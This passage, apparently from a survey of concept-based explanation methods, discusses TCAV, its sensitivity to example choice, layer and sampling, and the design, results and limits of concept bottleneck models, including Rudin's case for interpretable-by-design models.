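The paper's method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's representation among all the concepts and the label, and measures how much each concept explains after accounting for the others. In the last two layers of this classifier, the artefact explained less than 1% of the variation. For a classifier trained with the artefact in 90% of its melanoma pictures, it explained 43% of the variation in the final score. Both kinds of classifier encoded the artefact in their early layers, but only the unaffected one filtered it out later. A large share in a middle layer therefore doesn't prove that the classifier uses the concept in its prediction, so an auditor has to follow the concept through to the output.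 ICON also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains, so users can tell when their set of concepts is too small.

A more direct test is to change the concept in the picture and see whether the answer changes. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues defined the *causal concept effect* as

CaCE = E[f_k(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f_k(x) | do(C = 0)],

where f_k(x) is the network's output for label k, and C is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. If a classifier gives zebras an average probability of 0.9 with their stripes and 0.2 after someone edits the stripes out, the effect is 0.7.

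The difficulty is editing a picture so that only the concept changes. When a program draws the pictures, it can draw each one with and without the concept. For photographs, Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce the two versions, but the measured effect then includes the effect of anything else that model changes in the picture.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, also take into account that concepts affect one another. They combine a generator of pictures with a causal model of the concepts, so that changing one concept also changes those that it causes. Their explanations give the *probability of sufficiency*,

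P(ŷ = 1 after do(z = 1) | ŷ = 0, z = 0).

Bjøru and colleagues calculate the probability that adding concept z to a picture with neither the concept nor the label would make the model give the label. They demonstrate the method on classifiers of CelebA faces. The result is closer to what people usually mean by "because of" than a TCAV score is, but it depends on two further models being right. They stress that an explanation holds only under the assumptions used to produce it.

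### The examples determine the meaning

Kim and colleagues trained one CAV on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The pictures most similar to "CEO" showed pinstripes. The CAV evidently reflected the suits and ties in its training pictures. Kim and colleagues suggest using this kind of sorting to find biases in a set of examples. The result also shows that a CAV's meaning comes from the pictures used to train it, whatever name the user gives it.

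In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of images affects an explanation. They used three methods to explain a single network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and applied each method with two collections of annotated images: ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

The simplest method fits a weighted list of concepts that predicts the network's answers. The list can change with the image dataset used. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the list included "dog" with Pascal but not with ADE20k. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images.

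The other two methods were no more consistent. Network Dissection assigns concepts to single units. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the concepts it assigned to 123 units using each collection, and for 60 units the concepts were very different. It labeled one unit "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. For TCAV, they trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from each collection, and measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was below 0.1, although both CAVs usually detected their concept well in their own collection.

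These explanations depend on both the network and the collection of pictures used. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection that resembles the network's training data, but they acknowledge that few large collections have concept annotations. They tested each method on only one network, so the size of the effect may differ for other networks.

The quality of a CAV also depends on the pictures used as examples without the concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained a network to detect melanoma and made CAVs for the signs that dermatologists use. When they used random pictures as the contrasting set, the linear classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% when they instead used pictures that experts had marked as lacking the sign.

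But now the CAV for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other, probably because both had the same contrasting set of pictures without vessels. Pictures of either kind of vessel differ from that set mostly in showing vessels at all, so neither CAV captured much about regularity.

Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores, even though the scores looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Someone who had checked only whether the results made medical sense would have accepted them.

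Someone can also manipulate the examples on purpose. In *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, Brown and Kvinge (2021) subtly changed the concept pictures but not the network. Stripes then appeared unimportant for zebras, and corgis appeared important for honeycombs. Changes designed for one network also worked moderately well on others. An auditor who relies on TCAV therefore needs to know where the concept pictures came from, especially if the network's developer supplied them.

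### Directions that mix concepts

Even well-chosen examples can produce a CAV that contains a second concept, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They studied it with Elements, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. One network was trained on a version in which all combinations were equally common, and another on a version in which only triangles could be red. Both were trained to recognise striped triangles, regardless of colour. In the first network, only "striped" and "triangle" had consistently high TCAV scores. In the second, "red" did too.

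Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that the second network used redness, because it recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if everything red is a triangle, a network that treats red as one sign of a triangle will also make no mistakes on such pictures. Recolouring the shapes would have shown whether the network really responds to red or the CAV is misleading.

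Entanglement can be informative, because a user can compare CAVs to look for concepts that are associated in the training data. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle", for example, became more similar as the two occurred together more often in that data. Kim and colleagues expected related concepts to overlap and proposed *relative* CAVs, which separate examples of one concept from examples of another instead of from random pictures. A relative CAV for brown hair against black hair can ignore what the two have in common, but it measures only whether a picture is more like one than the other.

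Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trace part of the problem to the linear classifier. It is trained to separate two sets of pictures, and the direction that best separates them can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the representation.

For example, suppose one unit has the value c + d and another has the value d, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and d is unrelated variation such as brightness. A classifier can recover the concept perfectly by subtracting the second unit from the first, so the classifier's direction is proportional to (1, −1). But adding the concept to a picture changes only the first unit, so the concept's own direction is (1, 0). If a network's label score is the value of the second unit, the concept has no effect on the score. But the gradient is (0, 1), so the sensitivity along the classifier's direction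 is negative for every picture, and TCAV would indicate that the concept always lowers the label's score.

Pahde and colleagues replace the classifier's direction with one they call a pattern-CAV. For a concept that is either present or absent, it is the difference between two averages:

v = (mean of a(x) with the concept) − (mean of a(x) without it).

In the example, if the brightness d is the same on average in both sets, it cancels out, which leaves (1, 0) and a sensitivity of zero.

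They tested this on skin lesions, x-rays of hands and computer-generated birds, using pairs of pictures that differed only in the concept. The change in the representation within each pair gave the true direction. Pattern-CAVs were closer to it than the usual CAVs in all 13 convolutional layers of the network studied in most detail, although the usual CAVs separated the two sets better. In another test, one body part defined each species of bird, so the classifiers had to use that part. TCAV fully detected this in all three networks with pattern-CAVs, but in only one with the usual CAVs.

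The benefit was less consistent when Pahde and colleagues used CAVs to retrain networks that relied on a timestamp in pictures of skin lesions. In one network, a pattern-CAV reduced the share of relevance on the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while the best of the usual CAVs reduced it to 54%. In another, the pattern-CAV reduced it only from 30% to 28%. The researchers add that the usual CAVs may be better for detecting whether a concept is present.

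Averaging removes variation unrelated to the concept, but it cannot remove a second concept that tends to appear with the first. If the concept pictures are also brighter on average, the pattern-CAV will include brightness. This may be why a CAV of this type also failed in the tests by Rane and colleagues. They measured the importance of a timestamp that none of their networks had seen in training, so the score should have been zero. In the test pictures, the timestamp often appeared alongside the microscope artefact. The pattern-based score stayed at about 9%, and the score from the usual CAV varied between 0.5% and 11% across test collections.

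### Scores that change with the layer, the location and the sample

A network has many layers, and a user has to choose where to look for the concept. Nicolson and colleagues asked whether a CAV in one layer can have the same effect as a CAV in a later one. If f is the function that computes the later representation from the earlier one, this requires

f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂ for every input,

where a₁ is the earlier representation and v₁ and v₂ are the two CAVs. They prove that this is possible only if f is linear apart from a part that repeats itself exactly at intervals of v₁. A real network is very unlikely to have that form.

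To find out how much this matters, they checked whether a concept's TCAV scores in different layers were all above or all below the score for random CAVs. Their measure is 1 if all layers agree, 0 if they split evenly, and 0.5 if, for example, three layers out of four agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Most results were consistent, but 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results scored 0.5 or less. In the melanoma network, a ruler in the picture appeared to count towards malignancy in one layer and against it in another. The CAVs for the two layers were about equally accurate, so there was no reason to trust one over the other.

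*GCAV* (2025) proposes combining the CAVs from different layers into a single global one. This makes the scores vary much less across layers and leaves their average largely unchanged. But because the method itself produces this agreement, the agreement is not evidence that the scores are correct. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. If so, a global CAV would hide those differences.

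A CAV can also encode where the concept appears in the image. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left, they got a CAV for "stripes on the left". They tested such location-specific CAVs on a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left of a picture. The left-hand CAVs for "striped" and "triangle" scored high, while the right-hand ones often scored no better than random CAVs. Users can make these CAVs deliberately to learn whether a network treats the same concept differently in different places, but anyone who collects off-centre examples by accident will get a misleading score.

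TCAV scores also vary with the random pictures used. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same concept and network may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Experiments on images, text, tables and combinations of images and text were consistent with this.

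The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling. The score depends only on the sign of each input's sensitivity, and a sensitivity close to zero can change sign no matter how precisely the user has estimated the CAV. Averaging the score over s separate runs divides its variance by s. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a modest number of random pictures for a stable score, and a single large set for a stable direction. For the direction, they favour the difference of averages, which is also much faster to compute than a classifier.

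*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of positive sensitivities with a smooth function, so a small change in a sensitivity near zero changes the score only a little, even if its sign flips. With one setting, a single CAV gives the same average score as repeated runs, with no more variance. With another, the score is a calibrated probability that the concept positively influences the output.

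These repairs make TCAV more repeatable. They can't correct a set of examples that shows something other than the intended concept, because every run would repeat the same mistake.

Nicolson and colleagues don't think researchers should give up CAVs. They recommend testing several layers, checking whether related concepts have the expected similarities, and mapping which parts of the image contribute to each CAV. These checks worked in the melanoma network, where they led to the rejection of CAVs whose scores looked plausible. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but the checks make TCAV harder to use. Kim and colleagues wanted a tool that requires little or no expertise in machine learning, and few users with so little expertise could carry out these checks.

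### Concepts that are hard to learn and lists that are too long

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises the objects first and infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether the concepts are easier to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. They trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from a standard network's representation, and scored them on how well they ranked pictures with the concept above pictures without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For the CUB birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

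"Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the five most important concepts in one method's explanation of it all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Each of ten randomly chosen scenes had at least one concept in its top five that scored lower than the scene itself. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than screen doors, it probably doesn't use screen doors to recognise bathrooms.

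The comparison is not quite even, because the scene scores came from a network trained on scenes, while the concept scores came from only a linear classifier trained on top of a finished network. The network might also encode a concept in a form that a linear classifier misses. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat ease of learning as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

In a study with 125 online workers, they also tested how many concepts people can handle. Each participant saw ten pictures and had to work out which of four scenes the network had chosen for each one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Some participants were given a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones present in each picture, while the screen showed how their ticks added up to a score for each scene. Others saw ten example pictures for each scene instead.

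| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only pictures for which the correct ticks lead to the network's answer, and counted the scene with the highest score as the participant's prediction. Ticking every concept correctly would therefore have given 100%. All errors came from participants missing concepts in the picture or seeing ones that the annotations didn't contain. Longer concept lists took more time and did not improve accuracy. The advantage over example pictures was at most five percentage points, which is small given that the standard deviations within each group were 22 to 30 points.

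Participants then chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how often each type matched the network's answers. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts. That limit is based on what participants preferred, though their ability to recognize concepts had already dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16. The participants also had little background in machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. Existing methods use many more concepts than the study offered, with 1,197 in Network Dissection and 112 in the concept bottleneck model for CUB birds.

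## Ante-hoc explanation: models that decide through concepts

A developer who knows in advance which concepts matter can train a network to compute them, instead of searching for them in a finished network. A concept bottleneck model does this in two parts. The *concept encoder* g takes the input x and predicts a value for each named concept, and the *label predictor* f computes the label from those values:

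ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

The label predictor receives only the concept values, so the model gives two photographs with the same values the same label, however different they look. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary image classifier into such a model by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept's annotations.

### Reading and correcting a prediction

Suppose a model decides whether a bird belongs to a certain species, and answers yes if its score is above 0. Its linear label predictor gives "striped chest" a weight of 2.0 and "warm-coloured eyebrow" a weight of −1.5. For one photograph, the concept encoder predicts 0.2 for "striped chest" and 0.9 for "warm-coloured eyebrow".

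| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | Corrected value | New contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped chest | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1 | 2.00 |
| warm-coloured eyebrow | −1.5 | 0.9 | −1.35 | 0.9 | −1.35 |
| Score | | | −0.95 | | 0.65 |

The score is −0.95, so the model answers no. The eyebrow counts strongly against the species, and the model found little sign of a striped chest. These contributions explain the answer without a separate method, because the model added them up to reach it.

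A birdwatcher who sees a striped chest in the photograph can replace 0.2 with 1. This is a *concept intervention*. The label predictor recomputes the score, which rises to 0.65, and the answer changes to yes. The birdwatcher could have calculated this change beforehand, since raising the value by 0.8 at a weight of 2.0 adds 1.6 to the score. Setting the eyebrow to 0 instead would also have changed the answer, with a score of 0.40. The explanation therefore doesn't show which value is wrong, and someone has to check the photograph.

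An intervention changes only a number in the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve its estimate of arthritis severity, even if reducing the patient's swelling would not help the arthritis.

### Training the two halves

Training requires examples annotated with both concepts and labels. A concept loss measures how far the predicted concepts are from their annotations, and a label loss measures how far the predicted label is from the true one. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using them:

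- *Independent training* fits the two halves separately. The label predictor learns from the annotated concept values and receives predicted ones only when the finished model is in use.
- *Sequential training* fits the concept encoder first and then trains the label predictor on the encoder's output. The label predictor can adapt to the encoder's mistakes, for example by giving less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong.
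- *Joint training* fits both halves at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_C(g_j(x), c_j), where L_Y is the label loss, L_C the concept loss and c_j the annotation of concept j.

In joint training, the number λ sets the weight of the concept loss relative to the label loss. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary classifier and its concept names mean nothing. For values in between, the label loss also shapes the concept encoder, so the concept values can move away from their annotations if that helps predict the label.

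### Results on knee x-rays and birds

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays and on the CUB birds. For the knees, the model graded the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, that radiologists use to assign the grade. For the birds, it chose among 200 species using the 112 cleaned attributes.

| Model | Knees: root-mean-square error in grades | Birds: species identified correctly |
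|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 76.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 75.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 80.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 82.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on the knee task. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two training methods. The bird models predicted about 97% of the concept values correctly.

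On the knees, the sequential bottleneck also needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which all relationships are linear. Let d be the number of input values, k the number of concepts, and σ_C² and σ_Y² the variances of the noise in the concepts and the label. With a large training set, the ratio of the independent bottleneck's avoidable error to the ordinary model's is at most

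[(k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²] / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, a label variance of 1 and a concept variance of 0.1, the limit is 0.11 / 1.1 = 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it rises to about 0.5. So a bottleneck helps most when the input is large, the label is noisy, and the concepts are few and reliable.

To test interventions, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with annotated values, as a perfect expert would. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent bottleneck did best, because its label predictor had learned from annotated values. In a joint model with a very low λ, however, interventions slightly increased the error.

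The knee models used a small three-layer network as the label predictor, so their concepts had no fixed weights like those in the bird example. A user could learn what a concept did only by changing it and seeing what happened. Koh and colleagues found that interventions helped less when they used a linear label predictor instead, but could not explain why. A developer may therefore have to choose between a label predictor that is easy to read and one that responds well to corrections.

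Corrections also improved accuracy on the birds substantially, but it took several, partly because the researchers chose the concepts in random order. They corrected related attributes together, so one answer about wing colour set all the wing-colour concepts. These results are optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake, and because the "true" values were the majority values for the species, so each correction gave the model information about the species as well as the photograph.

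In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always appeared on its own type of background during training, and they shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network identified 37% of the birds, and the bottleneck models identified 50 to 52%. Several species share each concept, so a concept like "black wings" wasn't tied to a single background during training. The advantage depends on this sharing, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to provide it.

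### Learning concepts without annotations

Annotating data with concepts takes a lot of work. The self-explaining networks of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola avoid this by learning the concepts while they learn to predict the label. Users then have to name the concepts themselves, for example by calling one learned from handwritten digits a "diagonal stroke".

Self-explaining networks may also be less accurate than concept bottleneck models. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) compared the two designs using the same underlying network. On CUB, the self-explaining network identified 58.8% of the birds and the concept bottleneck model 64.2%. On a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, the figures were 76.4% and 81.6%.

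Sarkar and colleagues' own model was more accurate than either, with 65.3% and 85.7% when it had concept annotations. But it predicts the label in a separate branch that bypasses the concepts, and training merely encourages a second, concept-based prediction to agree with it. Despite the paper's title, the concepts only describe the decision, so correcting one would not change the main branch's answer.

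Part-prototype networks, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, tie learned concepts to pictures to make them recognisable. Each concept is a prototype, the stored representation of a patch from a training image. The network compares every patch of a new image with each prototype, takes the similarity of the closest match as the prototype's value, and computes the label from a weighted sum of these values. The explanation shows the two patches side by side and presents them as similar, for example part of the bird in the new image and part of a bird in a training image.

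The patches are similar in the network's representation, but they may not look similar to a person. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues deliberately altered a photograph so slightly that a person would not notice, and a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's belly. They also found that ordinary JPEG compression, which people barely see, could change the similarity scores. Even when two patches look alike, a reader cannot tell whether the network matched their colour, texture or shape, so showing the patches leaves much the same ambiguity as a saliency map.

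### Giving each concept a vector

A single number can represent how strongly a chest is striped, but not what the stripes look like. If the vocabulary is too small to determine the label, losing that detail may reduce accuracy. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines the bottleneck more generally. The concept encoder produces a vector of m numbers for each concept, and a scoring function turns the vectors into probabilities that the user can read. The original design is the case m = 1.

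Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, compute two vectors for each concept, one for its presence and one for its absence. The model combines them according to the predicted probability p:

ĉ = p · ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) · ĉ⁻.

A user corrects the concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the vectors. The label predictor receives the vector, while the explanation shows p.

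This makes the explanation harder to read than the table for the bird. Suppose a linear label predictor has weights (1, 2) for the two numbers in the "striped chest" vector. The presence vector is (1, 0) for one bird and (0, 1) for another. Both birds have p = 1, but "striped chest" contributes 1 to the first bird's score and 2 to the second's. The difference comes from something in the photographs that the concept's name and probability don't convey.

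### Letting one correction change related concepts

When the birdwatcher corrected "striped chest", the value of "warm-coloured eyebrow" stayed at 0.9. The standard bottleneck predicts each concept separately from the image, so correcting one does not update the others, even though concepts often occur together. For example, Park (2026) notes in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* that a bird with a black crown usually has a black throat too.

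Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed in 2024, represent these connections with a joint probability distribution. The encoder's raw concept scores η follow a multivariate normal distribution:

η ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)), P(c_j = 1) = σ(η_j),

where μ(x) gives the expected scores, the matrix Σ(x) records how they vary together, and σ turns a score into a probability. After a correction, the model finds a plausible score for the corrected concept and updates the others to fit it. Park objects that this update is only approximate, and that it requires solving an optimisation problem for every correction.

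Park's alternative assumes a number of hidden types, each with its own typical combination of concepts. In the bird example, suppose that the model considers two types:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the type before the correction | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of a striped chest | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Probability of the type after the correction | 0.8 | 0.2 |

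Before the correction, the two types together still give 0.2 for the chest and 0.9 for the eyebrow. Once the birdwatcher confirms the striped chest, Bayes' rule raises the probability of type 1 to (0.2 × 0.8) / 0.2 = 0.8. The eyebrow's value then falls to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.75, and the average score is 0.875 instead of 0.65.

On CUB, Park's model identified 72.4% of the birds, compared with 69.9% for the better of two stochastic bottlenecks and 67.3% for a bottleneck with independent yes-or-no concepts. On all four datasets in the comparison, it also benefited most from interventions.

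However, the connections come from the training data, so a correct answer about one concept can push another in the wrong direction if the bird is unusual. And where every bird of a species has the same annotations, a hidden type can come close to representing a species. One correction would then help by narrowing down the label rather than by using knowledge of how birds' features go together.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the developer specify the connections among concepts and labels in a graph. In its example with pictures of clothing, correcting "clothes" also updates "tops", which leads to the labels "T-shirt", "pullover" and "shirt". The graph limits which concepts can affect each label, so explanations are shorter and users have fewer values to check. But someone has to know which connections are appropriate.

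### Bottlenecks in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies the design to text. Its classifiers place a layer of concepts, labelled by another model, between a language model and a linear layer that predicts the label. On four text datasets, their accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model's, and on two of them it was slightly higher.

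Users can also remove a concept from the decision. When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" in a classifier of Yelp reviews, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of them as complaining about prices. In the other 21%, the "overpriced" unit may have responded to something other than high prices, or the language model may have missed some complaints.

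Writing text is harder, because no manageable list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore added a layer of unnamed units beside the concept layer, and the model uses both to choose each word or part of a word. But the model can then choose words using only the unnamed units. To discourage this, they train a small classifier to detect the concepts from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier fail.

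They tested the result by setting one concept to a high value and the others to zero, then checking whether the text matched the chosen concept.

| Texts | With the extra training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 82% | 57% |
| Yelp reviews | 95% | 69% |
| News | 85% | 52% |
| Encyclopedia entries | 76% | 21% |

The extra training evidently matters, since the same architecture responded much less reliably without it. But the vocabularies were tiny. The concepts were just the categories of each collection, such as world, sport, business and technology for the news, so a reader could learn the general topic behind a word but little else.

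Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, has a far larger vocabulary. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as an eight-billion-parameter model with 33,732 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. At each position in the text, it splits its internal representation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

Each named concept has its own vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each weighted by its concept's activation. The part û is the same kind of sum for the unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. Because the final layer is linear, the score of each possible next word is also a sum of contributions. Concept i, with activation k_i and vector K_i, adds k_i K_i · W_y to the score of word y, where W_y is the list of weights for that word.

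This sum is exact only because ε consists of whatever the concepts leave over. It would still be exact if the concepts were useless and ε contributed everything, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. To discourage this, they randomly drop ε during training and add losses that encourage correct concept predictions, a small ε, and unnamed concepts that don't duplicate the named ones. They also feed annotated concepts to the final layer, always at first and later about half the time, which combines features of independent and joint training.

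In the trained Steerling model, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to a prediction. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a user can read in words. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

Users can steer the text by adding a concept's vector to the model's internal state. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) also describes an interface for replacing the model's predicted concept activations with chosen values, the same kind of intervention as the birdwatcher's. At an earlier stage of training, some of the rarer concepts never became active however strongly the researchers added their vectors, so the researchers included steering in a later phase.

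### What the design guarantees and what it assumes

Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal from semantic faithfulness. An explanation is causally faithful if its terms take part in the computation and their stated contributions predict the effect of changing those terms. A bottleneck with a linear label predictor guarantees causal faithfulness by design. Semantic faithfulness requires that the names describe what the terms encode and that the named terms account for enough of the answer. In their example, a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender can be causally faithful without being semantically faithful.

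Training on annotations makes concept names more likely to be accurate but doesn't guarantee it. Koh and colleagues use concept accuracy on new examples to estimate alignment, and warn that this estimate can mislead when those examples contain the same accidental correlations as the training data.

The strict bottleneck also assumes that the vocabulary is complete, meaning that once the concepts C are known, the input X adds almost no information about the label Y (formally, I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0). Espinosa Zarlenga considers this unusual in practice. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" will lose accuracy. A developer can add unnamed units, as both language models do, but then the answer no longer depends only on the named concepts.

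The design also doesn't explain how the concept encoder arrives at its values. The encoder is an ordinary neural network, and the explanation covers only what happens after it. The table for the bird shows that "striped chest" had the value 0.2, but not which part of the photograph led to that value. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a study by Raman and colleagues in which bottleneck models continued to predict concepts after the researchers had covered the relevant part of the image. The species-wide annotations in CUB encourage this behaviour, because the concept loss rewards a model for predicting features that the photograph doesn't show.

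## What the difference between post-hoc and ante-hoc settles

Post-hoc and ante-hoc explanations often look alike, since both can be a list of concepts and weights beside an x-ray. Rudin argues that the difference between them is decisive when the stakes are high. In such cases, she says, developers should build models that are interpretable by design instead of trying to explain black boxes, which are models that are too complicated for people to follow or that their owners keep secret.

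### Rudin's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation is a separate account of the model, usually a second, simpler model that reproduces most of its answers.
2. The account can disagree with the model. If it matched perfectly, nobody would need the original model.
3. The user cannot tell where they disagree. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who doesn't know which 10% cannot rely on any of it.
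4. A model that computes its answer through its explanation has no such gap.

Even an imitation that always gave the same answers as the original model might not give them for the same reasons. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both, someone could build a fairly accurate imitation that predicts an arrest "because they are black", even though the original model doesn't use race.

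Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that the US justice system uses for parole and bail decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

### Measuring a model instead of imitating it

Some post-hoc methods explain a model without building a second one. TCAV uses the network's own gradients to measure how its score changes as its activations move in a concept's direction. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would reverse the model's answer, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan". Anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the debt figure and running the model again.

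Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, point out that counterfactuals are post-hoc and still truthful, although each describes only one case. They consider the source of an explanation's information more important than when someone extracts it. Information that comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features is truthful even if a separate algorithm extracts it later, but information from a second model or a different representation of the data may not be.

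Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong applies to explanations that try to replace the whole model. A measurement of the model can be incomplete without being wrong. TCAV is a mixed case by Sokol and Vogt's standard, because the gradient comes from the network but the concept's direction depends on pictures that the user chose. If those pictures show suits instead of chief executives, the score can accurately measure the network's sensitivity to suits but be wrongly labeled "chief executive".

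Post-hoc explanations can match a black box's reasoning by more than chance. In the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, TCAV scores were broadly consistent with how much each network relied on the object. This is evidence against critics who go further than Rudin and claim that any such match is a matter of chance. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes their view and argues against it.

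### Whether users can find the errors

A user who can run both the model and its imitation can check whether a particular input is among the 10% on which they disagree. But the two can give the same answer for different reasons, as in the prisoner example, and running both won't reveal that.

Many people who receive explanations cannot run either model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that when the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposing interests, post-hoc explanations are too ambiguous to meet legal requirements for transparency. A provider could exploit this ambiguity by manipulating TCAV scores, as in the example that made corgis seem important for honeycombs.

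Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations simplify and therefore lose information, so critics can always find an input on which a method fails. They don't think this should disqualify the method. They want researchers to establish for which models, tasks and inputs it is faithful enough to be useful. A method might work for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. With such results, Rudin's user would know where to trust an explanation, but Jacovi and Goldberg leave the measures of faithfulness for future work.

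### How much of a bottleneck is transparent

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a language model gives some words more weight than others. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

In a concept bottleneck model with a linear label predictor, the claim holds for the step from concepts to label. But the concept encoder is still a black box, so explaining why the model found a bone spur would take a saliency map or some other post-hoc method. Rudin's objection then applies to that explanation.

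Rudin's own example for images is a part-prototype network, and Rudin stresses that its comparisons between patches are its actual computations. Yet even Rudin has to guess what is being compared. In describing how the network recognises a clay-coloured sparrow, Rudin writes that one prototype "seems to be comparing the bird's head" with a typical one.

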